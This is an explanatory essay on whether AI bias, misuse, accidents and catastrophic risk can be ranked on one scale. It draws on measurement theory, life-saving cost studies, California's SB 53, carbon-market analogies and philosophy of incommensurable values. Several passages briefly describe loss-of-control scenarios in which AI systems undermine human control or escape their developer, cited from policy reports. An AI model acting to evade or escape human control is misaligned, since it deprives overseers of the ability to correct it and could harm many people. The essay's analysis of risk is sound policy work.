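# Whether AI bias, misuse, accidents and catastrophic risk can be measured on one scale

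## What it would take to measure AI harms on one scale

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms people in several ways and could harm them in ways nobody has yet seen. Courts have relied on software that misjudged defendants along racial lines. Hackers use chatbots to help deceive their targets. Cars that partly drive themselves have crashed and killed people, and some researchers think a future AI system could slip out of human control and cause human extinction. Regulators, funders and companies cannot give all of these their full attention, so they have to choose. To make the choice easier, some people propose a single scale that would rank every kind of AI harm in one order or measure them all in one unit. Critics reply that the harms have no common unit, or that a scale extending to extinction would make discrimination and fraud look negligible.

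### Four kinds of harm

COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether a defendant would offend again, is a standard example of a biased decision system. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of cases from a public database of AI incidents, describes a 2016 analysis of the program by the news organisation ProPublica. The analysis found that COMPAS had wrongly marked black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants, and had wrongly marked white defendants as low risk about twice as often as black defendants. Judges consulted the scores when they set bail and sentences. The analysis covered more than 18,000 people scored in 2013 and 2014, and Hoffmann thinks the program probably contributed to thousands of unjust decisions in those two years.

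In deliberate misuse, the user intends harm but the developer does not. Hoffmann's examples include state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China who used OpenAI's ChatGPT for phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or other secrets). Their targets were in defence, cybersecurity and cryptocurrency.

Accidents are harms that nobody intended. Driver-assistance systems have led to numerous crashes, some of them fatal, and American road-safety investigators found many in which the car handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. Other accidents are harder to notice. In Arkansas, an algorithm that allotted hours of home care to disabled people mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and got the hours wrong for more than 19% of the people in the programme. Neither the agency nor the vendor noticed until a lawsuit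 forced them to inspect the software.

Catastrophic risk has to be assessed from a scenario rather than an actual case. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments initiated after a 2023 summit, describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. In the worst versions, humanity is marginalised or goes extinct. For loss of control to happen, AI systems would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the danger in time.

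These four labels overlap because they describe different things. Bias is a type of harm, misuse and accident are causes, and catastrophe is a size, so a single event can fit several labels. Hoffmann counts biased output as a form of AI failure, alongside errors and malfunctions, which makes COMPAS an accident as well as a case of bias. Trolls who mass-reported minority creators' TikTok videos to get the platform's moderation software to remove them committed misuse with a discriminatory result. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, alongside fabricated facts and faulty code, but add that a person could also instruct a system to undermine human control.

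In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) tried to merge 65 existing classifications of AI risk into one, but categories of cause did not map onto categories of hazard or harm. They produced two taxonomies instead. One classifies causes by whether a human or an AI acted, whether the act was intentional, and whether it came before or after release. The other classifies risks by subject area, such as discrimination, misinformation and misuse.

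The main danger in the overlap between categories is double counting. A total with one column each for bias, misuse, accidents and catastrophes will count some events twice. The remedy is to record the cause, the type of harm and the size as separate facts about each event. The cause should affect the total only if intent itself makes a harm worse, and whether it does is a moral question.

Another problem is that the sources cover different harms. The incident database behind Hoffmann's study includes only harms and near misses that have already happened. Bengio and colleagues covered bias and privacy in their 2025 edition but narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. None of these sources compares the harm from COMPAS with extinction.

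### Likelihood and severity

The European Union's AI Act, whose definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, treats risk as a combination of two things, the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Bengio and colleagues define it in nearly the same words. "Combination" leaves the arithmetic open. The usual choice is to multiply the size of each possible harm by its probability and add up the results, which gives the expected harm:

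expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

where each p is a probability and each h is the size of the harm that goes with it. By this rule a 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths has the same expected harm as the certainty of a thousand deaths. That much is easy when every h is a number of deaths. It is much harder when one h is a death and another is a biased bail decision, because someone then has to supply the numbers, and not every kind of number will survive the multiplication.

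### Why averages need more than order

The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how much their numbers can change without changing what they mean. Perrier (2025) applies this classification to AI in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*. An ordinal scale gives only order. A leaderboard, for example, ranks model A above model B without showing by how much, and any relabelling that keeps the order preserves all the information. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, the gaps between numbers have a definite size but the zero is arbitrary, so one can replace every x with ax + b, where a is positive. A ratio scale has a true zero, so only the unit can change, from x to ax. Perrier's examples are training time and energy use. Deaths, dollars and days in jail are also measured on ratio scales.

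Suppose an agency grades AI incidents from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). System A has had three incidents, graded 1, 1 and 5, and System B has had three, all graded 3. The average is about 2.3 for A and 3 for B, so B looks worse. If the agency relabels its top grade as 50 instead of 5, the order of the grades stays the same, but A's average rises to about 17 and A looks far worse. If the grades only show order, neither set of labels is more correct, and the averages can't show which system is worse. People still average such grades. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), for example, does so for an MIT-led expert survey with severity levels of unequal width.

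Ranking incidents by severity is sometimes enough to show which system has the higher average. If each system's incidents are lined up from mildest to worst, and B's incident is at least as bad as A's at every position and worse at one, then B has the higher average under any labels that respect the order. The ranking is not enough when each system has the worse incident at some position, as in the example, where A has the mildest incidents and also the single worst one. Comparisons between present harms and catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, societal collapse or extinction, tend to follow this pattern.

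Average harms can be compared on an interval scale. If every score x becomes ax + b, with a positive, every average m becomes am + b, so the system with the higher average still has it. Expected harm is an average weighted by probability, so it also needs at least an interval scale. Comparing total harm across different numbers of incidents or people requires a ratio scale, on which zero means no harm. If one incident scores 10 and three others score 3 each, the totals are 10 and 9. An interval scale permits adding 1 to every score, which changes the totals to 11 and 12. This reverses the ranking because the 1 is added once to the first total and three times to the second.

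### Three tasks for one measure

Carbon dioxide equivalent shows why people want a single scale. It counts a tonne of methane as roughly 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the amount that would trap about the same heat over a century, so a government can add methane from rice fields to carbon dioxide from power stations. The conversion works because the gases all cause warming, but AI harms have no physical effect in common.

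Greenhouse gases can be compared by how much warming they cause, but AI harms have no shared effect of this kind, so people have to compare them by judgement. They would have to decide how much each kind of harm counts relative to the others, combine measured frequencies with probabilities estimated by judgement, and add up harms to different people. Each task raises its own objections, and a person can accept the answer to one while rejecting the answer to another.

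An exchange rate fixes how much of one harm counts as equal to a given amount of another, for example dollars per death. Many AI harms already have a decent scale of their own, such as days of detention for COMPAS, hours of care for the Arkansas error, and lives for the car crashes. But there are no exchange rates between these scales, and the law offers little help. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" may involve a death or serious damage to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Any one of these is enough, and the definition gives no rate between them. Two officials who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about how many days of wrongful detention count as equal to one death.

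Measuring harms on one scale also requires estimating their likelihood. ProPublica could count COMPAS's mistakes, but nobody can count past losses of control on the scale that Bengio and colleagues have in mind, so any probability for one is a degree of belief. Counted figures have their own weaknesses. Hoffmann's database had more than 1,200 entries by October 2025, but it depends on press coverage and so favours attention-grabbing cases, and one entry can stand for many separate injuries. Slow harms, such as the effect on education of relying too heavily on AI, rarely show up as incidents at all. People can disagree about whether an expert panel's 5% is the same sort of number as a measured 5% or too unreliable to go into the same sum.

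Of these tasks, adding harms across people has the simplest arithmetic. If a wrongful night in jail counts as 1 and a death counts as 10,000, then 10,001 such nights outweigh the death. But people who accept the exchange rate and the probabilities can still dispute whether many small harms ever add up to one grave harm, or whether it matters that the small ones fall mostly on one racial group.

### Incommensurable and incomparable

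Critics of a single scale often call the harms incommensurable, which is different from calling them incomparable. Two harms are incommensurable if they lack a common unit of value, and incomparable if neither is worse than the other and they are not equally bad. *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh, 2021) makes a similar distinction. It calls values such as liberty and equality incommensurable when they cannot be reduced to a common measure, and options such as training for law or for philosophy incomparable when neither seems at least as good as the other.

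Chang (2013), however, observes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that philosophers have used "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Incommensurable Values*, calls two things incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good, which is what "incomparable" means in the plainer usage. The entry reserves "incomparable" for cases where no positive relation of value holds at all, because some philosophers believe in a further relation besides better, worse and equal. Someone who hears that bias and extinction are "incommensurable" should ask which sense the speaker means.

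Extinction is worse than one biased bail decision, and hardly anyone needs a conversion rate to see that. The two harms may be incommensurable, meaning that they share no common unit, but they are comparable. If all AI harms were like this pair, they could be ranked on a single ordinal scale, which would limit the use of averages and expected harm.

Harms are harder to compare when the pair is less lopsided, such as several thousand unjust detentions against a dozen deaths in road crashes. It may help to ask in what respect one is worse, because the detentions could be the graver breach of rights and the crashes the graver loss of life, but somebody still has to decide how much each respect counts. If some pairs turn out to be incomparable all things considered, the result is a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Perrier expects something similar for AI capability,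 where one system may beat another at some tasks and lose at others. Whether any AI harms are incomparable depends on arguments about value, which the definitions cannot settle.

### Total risk and the next unit of effort

Even a measure that did all of this could mislead whoever sets the budget. The total risk of a problem is how much harm it threatens, while the marginal benefit of working on it is how much harm the next unit of effort would remove. Suppose problem A threatens 1,000 units of harm and another million dollars would remove 2 of them, while problem B threatens 50 units and the same million would remove 10. Problem A has the greater total risk, but the next million dollars would remove five times as much harm if spent on B.

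The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced this question around 1990. The Illinois Municipal Review (1990) reported that officials were frustrated with a "chemical of the month" pattern and wanted to put resources where they would do the most good, which meant considering the feasibility and cost of fixes as well as the risk of each problem. The agency's administrator asked its Science Advisory Board to review an earlier comparison of environmental risks, and the EPA published the board's advice as *Reducing Risk* (1990). According to the journal article *Challenges to environmental engineers*, one of the board's subcommittees concluded that the agency should set priorities by the potential for risk reduction.

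Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, hope that a clear understanding of AI risks will let institutions act in proportion to how severe and likely those risks are. This rule goes by the total size of each risk. It leads to roughly the same spending as the EPA advisers' rule if the same money buys larger reductions in larger risks, but there is no general reason to expect that it does. For loss of control, Bengio and colleagues think it is unclear whether current lines of research on misaligned AI will be enough as systems become more capable.

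A guide to marginal benefit still requires the three tasks. To compare a hundred fewer wrongful detentions with a slightly smaller chance of catastrophe, someone has to choose an exchange rate, judge a probability and add across people, and also estimate what the money would achieve. The guide is less demanding in one way, because a funder with six proposals only has to compare those six and can leave most other AI harms unranked.

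## The case for a single measure

Supporters of a single measure argue that regulators already compare these risks when they divide their budgets. Suppose a regulator has ten inspectors and sends eight to audit hiring software and two to examine the most capable AI models. The regulator has judged that an eighth inspector does more good auditing hiring software than a third would do examining those models, even if nobody wrote that judgement down. Supporters think officials make such judgements better when they make them openly and in one unit.

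### Every budget already ranks harms

Standard advice on managing risk assumes that risks can be ranked. Saeri and colleagues, who surveyed experts on the severity of 24 AI risks, cite two examples. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that organisations must prioritise risks, because their resources are limited and some risks are more severe than others. ISO 31000, a general international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and divide their effort in proportion to expected harm.

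NIST's advice to triage risks requires only a ranking, but ISO's advice to put in effort in proportion to expected harm requires a ratio scale. To follow ISO's advice, an agency that spends three times as much on one risk as on another has to know that the first has three times the expected harm.

Supporters of a single measure argue that an agency has to choose where to send its inspectors even if it refuses to weigh deaths against biased decisions, a comparison some people find distasteful. They add that this choice implies a ranking, which outsiders cannot correct unless they can see it. If the agency publishes its weights, a civil rights group can object that the weight on wrongful detention is too low, and a safety researcher can dispute the probability of catastrophe. The charity evaluator GiveWell works in roughly this way. It estimates what each outcome costs, such as about $7,000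 to avert the death of a child under five with malaria nets, and then compares outcomes such as averted deaths and higher incomes using explicit "moral weights" that donors can see and dispute.

This is a good argument for making comparisons explicit, but it doesn't justify a single scale. The regulator may have sent eight inspectors to the hiring tools because audits work well there or because a statute requires them. An official can defend that choice in public without ranking every AI harm.

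### Lives lost to uneven spending

The best-known evidence that unexamined priorities lead to avoidable deaths comes from Tammy Tengs and John Graham, who studied the cost of saving a year of life at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis in the 1990s. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) gathered published estimates for 587 interventions and adjusted them to common definitions. The median intervention cost $42,000 per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 in medicine, $48,000 in injury prevention, and $2.8 million in the control of toxic substances.

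In a second study, Tengs and Graham estimated the combined effect of these differences. They had national figures for only 185 of the measures. They asked experts what share of the target population received each one, used the answers to estimate current spending and its results, and then calculated what the same money could have done. Tengs wrote in a report for the think tank NCPA that the 185 measures cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life, and that the same money could have saved about 1,230,000.

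In the calculation, measures are funded in order of cost per year of life saved, starting with the lowest, until the money runs out. If measures can be funded in part, no other plan saves more years with the same budget, because any other plan pays for some expensive years while leaving cheaper ones unfunded. In Tengs's figures, the money ran out at about $600,000 per year of life.

Two of the programmes show what a transfer would do. The country spent $2.8 million a year on controlling radioactive emissions at plants that refine phosphorus, at a cost of $5.4 million per year of life saved. Screening black newborns for sickle-cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, cost $236 per year of life, but a fifth of these babies went unscreened. Screening them too would have cost about $45,000 a year:

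gain from screening: $45,000 ÷ $236 ≈ 190 years of life

loss from emission control: $45,000 ÷ $5,400,000 ≈ 0.008 years of life, or about three days

Tengs also tried cruder rules on a set of ten measures with a budget of about $210 million. Actual spending saved about 7,600 years of life, and funding by cost per year of life would have saved about 9,300. Funding the measures that affected the most people would have saved about 9,000, around four-fifths of the possible gain over actual spending. With only ten measures this may be luck, but it suggests that a rough ranking can sometimes achieve most of the gain.

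*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling, 2002) is the sharpest critique of Tengs and Graham's study. Tengs and Graham's best-known finding was that better spending would save 60,200 more lives a year. They also found that the country could instead save as many lives as before and cut its costs by $31.1 billion. That is more than the $21.4 billion it was spending, presumably because some measures, such as advising pregnant women to stop smoking, save more money than they cost.

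Heinzerling's most damaging objection is that some of the money to be moved between programmes was not being spent in the first place. Of the 185 measures, 90 were environmental controls, and the EPA had implemented only 11 of them. Tengs replied that the study had assumed zero implementation for only 20 measures in all, so it must have treated at least 59 environmental controls as partly in force when no agency had put them into effect. Tengs explained that, according to the experts, there might be some implementation even without a rule. Heinzerling thinks it very unlikely that companies would volunteer for controls this expensive, and it is hard to disagree.

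The list also included some measures more than once. Emission controls at phosphorus plants appeared five times. Two estimates for the same arsenic controls at glass plants were $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life saved.

So 60,200 is probably too high, though Heinzerling could not work out by how much, because Tengs and Graham did not publish which measures they had counted as implemented. People also misinterpreted the figure. Over half of the possible gain lay in medicine, and rearranging the EPA's spending would have produced less than 2% of it. Graham nevertheless called the existing pattern "statistical murder" and used the research to argue for an overhaul of federal regulation.

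The sickle-cell comparison is more reliable than the total. Even if the emission controls cost a hundredth of the estimate, or $54,000 per year of life, screening would still save more than 200 times as many years for the same money. But the comparison doesn't show that the lack of a common measure caused the problem, because anyone could already count years of life. Part of the difficulty is that the money belongs to different people. If a regulator drops the phosphorus rule, the refineries keep the savings and have no particular reason to spend them on screening newborns.

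Tengs and Graham counted only years of life, so non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems had no effect on the result, as Tengs acknowledged. They also reduced the value of future years of life by 5% for each year of delay. Heinzerling points out that at this rate a billion deaths 500 years from now count for less than one death today. Anyone designing a scale for AI harms that includes human extinction would have to decide whether to keep this discount.

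### A common price for unlike harms

Tengs and Graham compared different ways of saving lives, but an AI regulator would have to compare deaths with wrongful detentions or losses of privacy. There is an economic argument that pricing these harms inconsistently is also wasteful, and it doesn't require knowing the right prices.

Suppose a transport office can fund a programme that prevents 2 deaths for $4 million or one that prevents 100 wrongful detentions for $1 million, and it funds the first. A justice office can prevent 2 deaths for $2 million or 100 wrongful detentions for $3 million, and it funds the second. Together the offices spend $7 million. The two programmes they turned down would have prevented as many deaths and detentions for $3 million.

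The transport office acts as if a death were at least 200 times as bad as a detention, since it pays $2 million to prevent a death but won't pay $10,000 to prevent a detention. The justice office acts as if a death were at most about 33 times as bad, since it pays $30,000 to prevent a detention but won't pay $1 million to prevent a death. No single set of prices could have led to all four decisions. Supporters can therefore argue that common prices are worth having even if nobody can prove them correct. Harsanyi's theorem is a more formal argument from consistency, which derives a weighted sum of individual welfare from conditions on rational choice.

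However, an official who saw all four programmes side by side could spot this waste without any prices, because the pair that the offices turned down does just as well on both harms and costs less. A common price is more useful when hundreds of offices never see each other's options, because each can apply it alone. But offices can apply a bad price as consistently as a good one. If every office valued a wrongful detention at one dollar, their decisions would be consistent but would hardly ever prevent one.

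### Prices implied by legal thresholds

If officials need a common price, they may already have one. Some AI laws and company policies define catastrophe by a number of people harmed or a sum of money in damage, and dividing the sum by the number of people gives an apparent price per person.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most capable AI models. Its enacted text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has the same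 thresholds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a far higher threshold. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework, but the company was still applying it to its Astra model in September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The company has a separate policy for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with a threshold close to California's.

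| Text | People | Damage | Implied price per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Roughly $100 million |
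| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | $20 million |

The $100 million figure is very rough, because the Preparedness Framework gives only orders of magnitude. Dividing a loss of $100 billion by 10,000 people gives $10 million per person, while dividing a loss of nearly $1 trillion by 1,000 gives nearly $1 billion.

American agencies already put a price on preventing a death, which economists call the value of a statistical life. It is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. Agencies set their own figures, and the US Department of Transportation adopted $13.7 million for 2024. In the 1990s, Tengs's report for NCPA cited estimates of $3 million to $7 million. The $20 million in the state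 laws is about one and a half times the transport figure, close enough that a supporter of a single scale might conclude that legislators have a rough exchange rate in mind.

SB 53 joins its two thresholds with "or", which undermines this conclusion. An exchange rate would let officials add the two kinds of harm together. At $20 million a person, an incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage would total $1.7 billion, well over the damage threshold. Under SB 53 the same incident falls short, because neither number passes its own threshold. The law can set a threshold for each harm without treating the two thresholds as equally bad, just as a hospital can admit anyone with a very high fever or a broken leg without deciding that those are equally bad.

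The definitions have other features that would be odd if they were meant to put a dollar value on harm. Both state laws count a serious injury the same as a death and exclude any fall in share value, however large. OpenAI would have to value a life at $20 million in one policy and perhaps $100 million in the other. OpenAI says the two policies have different purposes, with the governance framework meeting legal requirements and the Preparedness Framework setting a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size.

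The thresholds also changed in a way that is hard to explain as a change in the value of life. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the original New York bill, which set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion. That implies $10 million a person. An earlier Californian draft, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, had almost the same numbers, but a later Assembly analysis of SB 53 gives 50 people instead of 100. The implied price of a person doubled in both states, while the $1 billion did not change.

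New York legislators seem to have amended the RAISE Act to match California's law. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*, the governor signed the changes in March 2026 to bring the act closer to California's approach. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the amendment copied California's revenue test for large developers and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

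A weaker version of the inference holds. Suppose legislators cared only about preventing harm, and the legal duties cost the same and worked equally well for deadly incidents and expensive ones. Legislators would then want the two thresholds to mark equally bad outcomes, since otherwise they would regulate some milder risks and ignore some worse ones. On those assumptions, $20 million would be the price of a death. Someone who thinks 50 deaths are far worse than $1 billion in damage can fairly ask why the law treats them alike, and can ask the same about severity tables, which define each level of severity separately for several kinds of harm. But even on this reading, the state laws only give a rate between bodily harm and property damage, and don't put a number on discrimination or wrongful detention.

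### Caps and permits

A regulator with a countable unit can compare harms, cap the total and let companies trade their shares of it, as the European Union has done with carbon emissions since 2005. In February 2026 Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposed a similar market for compute, the processing power that developers use to train AI models. Cloud providers already meter and bill compute by the hour, and Christoph thinks regulators could verify it much as they measure emissions at a smokestack. SB 53 already uses a compute threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models it covers.

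Under the proposal, a regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the compute available for them in a given period. Developers would need permits, which they could buy and sell. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and their findings would set a multiplier on the number of permits that developer needs. Random audits and rising penalties would make cheating more expensive than compliance, and money from permit auctions could pay for auditors in countries that lack them.

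Suppose a developer wants to use 100 units of compute and permits cost $1 million each. It needs 150 permits if its multiplier is 1.5, but only 80 if its multiplier is 0.8. Safeguards that lowered its multiplier from 1.5 to 0.8 would save it $70 million, so it has a reason to spend up to that much on them. The multiplier also changes how much compute the cap allows. If the regulator issues 1,000 permits, developers with a multiplier of 0.8 could use 1,250 units of compute in total, but developers with a multiplier of 1.5 could use only about 667.

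Christoph concedes that "Compute is not harm" and wants permits to work alongside incident reporting and rules for particular applications. The harm from a unit of compute depends on what the model does, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it. A program like COMPAS needs very little compute, so a cap on large training runs would do nothing about biased bail decisions. As developers find more efficient training methods, they can also build more dangerous models with the same number of permits.

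Christoph replies to such worries that imperfect pricing is better than none. Christoph cites the European carbon market, where covered emissions have fallen by roughly 47% even though regulators issued too many permits at first and prices crashed, but does not separate the market's effect from other causes of the fall. The comparison also makes compute look like a better measure than it is. The carbon market's early mistakes were about the number of permits, and regulators could fix them by tightening the cap, but tightening a cap on compute would not make compute a better measure of harm.

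Banking is a closer parallel, and Christoph mentions it too. Regulators require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets, so they have to judge how risky each asset is as well as how much it is worth. In a compute market, evaluators would make that judgement when setting the multiplier. An evaluator might find that a developer's new model is less useful for making biological weapons than its last one but much better at hacking, and would have to decide which change matters more.

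## The case that the harms differ in kind

Some philosophers think that a question like the compute-market evaluator's can lack an answer even when all the facts are known. Some lawyers argue instead that an improvement on one side should not make up for a harm on the other, whichever matters more. Their argument could hold even if such questions always have answers.

### The small-improvement argument

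Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly stops payments to 2,000 people, nearly all of them from one ethnic minority, and the agency takes a month to restore the money. Suppose also that a faulty AI system brings down a payment network for a day and costs businesses $40 million. A regulator could study both failures and find neither one worse without having to conclude that they are equally bad.

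Now suppose the outage had cost $39.9 million. It would have been a slightly milder outage, but the regulator would probably still not find it milder than the benefits failure. If the two had really been equal, even a tiny reduction should have tipped the balance, just as trimming a millimetre off one of two equal sticks makes it the shorter one. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and it runs as follows:

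1. Neither the benefits failure nor the $40 million outage is worse than the other.
2. The $39.9 million outage is less bad than the $40 million outage.
3. The $39.9 million outage is not less bad than the benefits failure.
4. If the benefits failure and the $40 million outage were equally bad, anything less bad than the outage would also be less bad than the benefits failure. Step 3 rules this out.
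5. So neither failure is worse, and they are not equally bad either.

Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, trace the current debate to a test that the philosopher Joseph Raz proposed in 1986. Raz called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and some third option is or could be better than only one of them. His example was a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where a slightly better legal career would still not be better than the musical one.

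Herlitz (2025), in *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*, gives a general way to find pairs of harms that satisfy the first step, using health care as the example. As long as neither kind of harm outranks every amount of the other, one can adjust the amounts until neither side is worse. An outage that costs $1,000 is milder than the benefits failure, and one that costs $100 billion is presumably worse, so the crossover lies in between. A single scale has to put it at one exact figure. If that figure is $40 million, an outage that costs one dollar less is the milder failure. Critics find it more believable that the crossover is a range.

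The argument does not show how wide the range is. If it runs from $39 million to $41 million, a regulator who uses $40 million will rarely go wrong, but if it runs from $1 million to $10 billion, any exact figure is close to meaningless. Herlitz also lists conditions that make such cases likely, including that the options do not differ grossly in how far they meet the standard. Extinction and one biased bail decision fail that condition, so the argument gives no reason to doubt that extinction is worse.

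A simpler explanation for the regulator's hesitation is that an exact crossover exists but nobody knows where it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers explain all such cases this way. Ignorance must account for some of the hesitation over real AI failures, since an agency may not know how many claimants lost their homes. Defenders of the argument think the hesitation would remain even if all such facts were known. That seems right, but it relies on intuition and won't persuade someone who is already convinced that an exact answer exists.

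### Incomparability, parity or vagueness

Philosophers who accept the range disagree about how the options inside it compare. Raz thought that these options are incomparable, meaning that no relation of value holds between them.

Ruth Chang thinks they are comparable by a fourth relation, which Chang calls being "on a par". The argument for parity starts from a comparison everyone can make, that the $100 billion outage is worse than the benefits failure. The outage's cost then falls by $100,000 at a time. According to Chang, such a small change in one respect cannot turn two comparable things into incomparable ones. So the outage stays comparable with the benefits failure at every step, including at $40 million, where it is neither worse nor milder nor equally bad. The weakness of this argument is that it resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap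 into something else, but if we accept that at every step, we must conclude that a single grain is a heap.

John Broome, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, argues that the range exists only because "better" and "worse" are vague. The word "bald" is vague in the same way. It has no exact boundary, so some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. There are many acceptable ways to make a vague word exact. One might put the point where the outage becomes worse than the benefits failure at $10 million, another at $35 million and another at $90 million. A comparison is definitely true if it is true on all of them. The $1,000 outage is therefore definitely milder than the benefits failure, but at $40 million it is indeterminate which is worse.

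One advantage of this view is that it allows for degrees. The claim that an outage is worse than the benefits failure is stronger for an $80 million outage than for a $20 million one, because the larger outage comes out worse on more of the acceptable crossovers. If both outages were incomparable with the benefits failure, this difference would be harder to explain. Broome once had a more ambitious argument that relied on a general principle about comparisons, but he now accepts that the philosopher Luke Elson has found a counterexample to that principle. The small-improvement argument can't decide between the two views. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from the indeterminacy that vague comparatives produce.

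Chang's main objection to Broome, in the same collection as Andersson and Herlitz's introduction, is that people can settle a vague question by decree but not a hard comparison. If we agree to call a borderline man bald, no question remains. But if an agency declares that each wrongly stopped benefit counts as $20,000 of damage, which makes the two failures exactly equal, it seems just as unclear as before whether they are equally bad. Other philosophers reply that the remaining unease comes from the high stakes. Chang answers with the example of a teacher who has to say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. The stakes are very low, and a decree still does not settle the question. This is a fair point, but "poverty" is surely vague, and people still dispute official definitions of it after a government has fixed them.

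A single scale is easier to defend if Broome is right that the range is vagueness. In that case, $20,000 per stopped benefit is one acceptable way to make a vague comparison exact. It is arbitrary, but nobody can show that it is wrong. If Raz or Chang is right, any exact rate misdescribes every pair inside the range because, as Herlitz points out, two numbers must be equal or one must be greater.

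### Choosing without a ranking

One objection is that people choose between such goods all the time, as the regulator did when it divided ten inspectors between hiring software and AI models.

But not every budget implies a ranking of harms. On one theory of rational choice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with the economist Amartya Sen, an option is justified if no alternative is better. Several options can pass that test without being equal. The regulator may have faced five ways to divide the inspectors, none better than another, and picked one. Chang accepts that people can choose freely between options that are on a par, but thinks that nothing could justify a choice between options that were truly incomparable.

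This freedom can be as wasteful as the transport and justice offices' inconsistent prices. Suppose one office prevents a $40 million outage rather than the benefits failure, and another prevents an identical benefits failure rather than a $41 million outage. If both outages fall within the range, neither office has chosen a worse option, but the opposite choices would together have prevented $1 million more damage, a loss Herlitz calls value leakage.

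Broome and Chang disagree about whether anyone has made a mistake in cases like this. On Broome's view someone must have, because wherever we put the exact crossover, at least one office chose the worse option, although it may be indeterminate which. Chang thinks such losses can be rational, since hard choices give people room to change direction in life, even at a loss. That view is much more attractive for someone who leaves banking for interior design than for two public offices, which have no lives to direct and are spending other people's money. Leakage therefore strengthens the case for common prices, even if the underlying values are incommensurable.

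### Harms that people refuse to price

*Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (Chang, 2001) sets out and criticises Raz's second argument, which concerns what it means to value something. Most people would indignantly refuse a million dollars to end a friendship, and Raz thinks that anyone who lacked this reaction would be incapable of friendship. Those who refuse cannot believe that the friendship is worth less than the money, or the same. Raz denies that they believe it is worth more, because then they should be glad to buy friends, and they are not. He concludes that a friend must believe that friendship and money are incomparable.

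Raz knew that people give up friendships for money indirectly, for example by moving to a distant city for a better job. They also accept higher wages for work that exposes them to carcinogens, though most would refuse a lump sum for the same exposure. Raz thought the direct exchange symbolises a lack of respect that the indirect one doesn't. This may explain some of the hostility to a single scale for AI harms. A government that spends a limited sum on preventing discrimination makes the trade indirectly, but if it publishes a table that equates one act of discrimination with $20,000, it makes the trade directly. People can find the table offensive without objecting to the budget.

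The offence does not show that the comparison is impossible. Chang points out that a good friend can believe a friendship is worth more than a dollar, and thinks Raz has mistaken an emphatic ranking for the absence of one. In an encyclopedia article cited earlier, Chang adds that the relation between friendship and money looks lopsided, whereas incomparability applies equally in both directions. Someone who says that discrimination has no price may likewise mean that no ordinary sum could outweigh it, which would still place discrimination on the scale, though very high.

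Even rankings that put one value far above another have exceptions. Human life seems plainly more important than good food, but Chang imagines an emergency doctor who could spend 20 hours a day saving lives and works only 16 to leave time for fine meals. Few people would say this doctor has misjudged the value of life.

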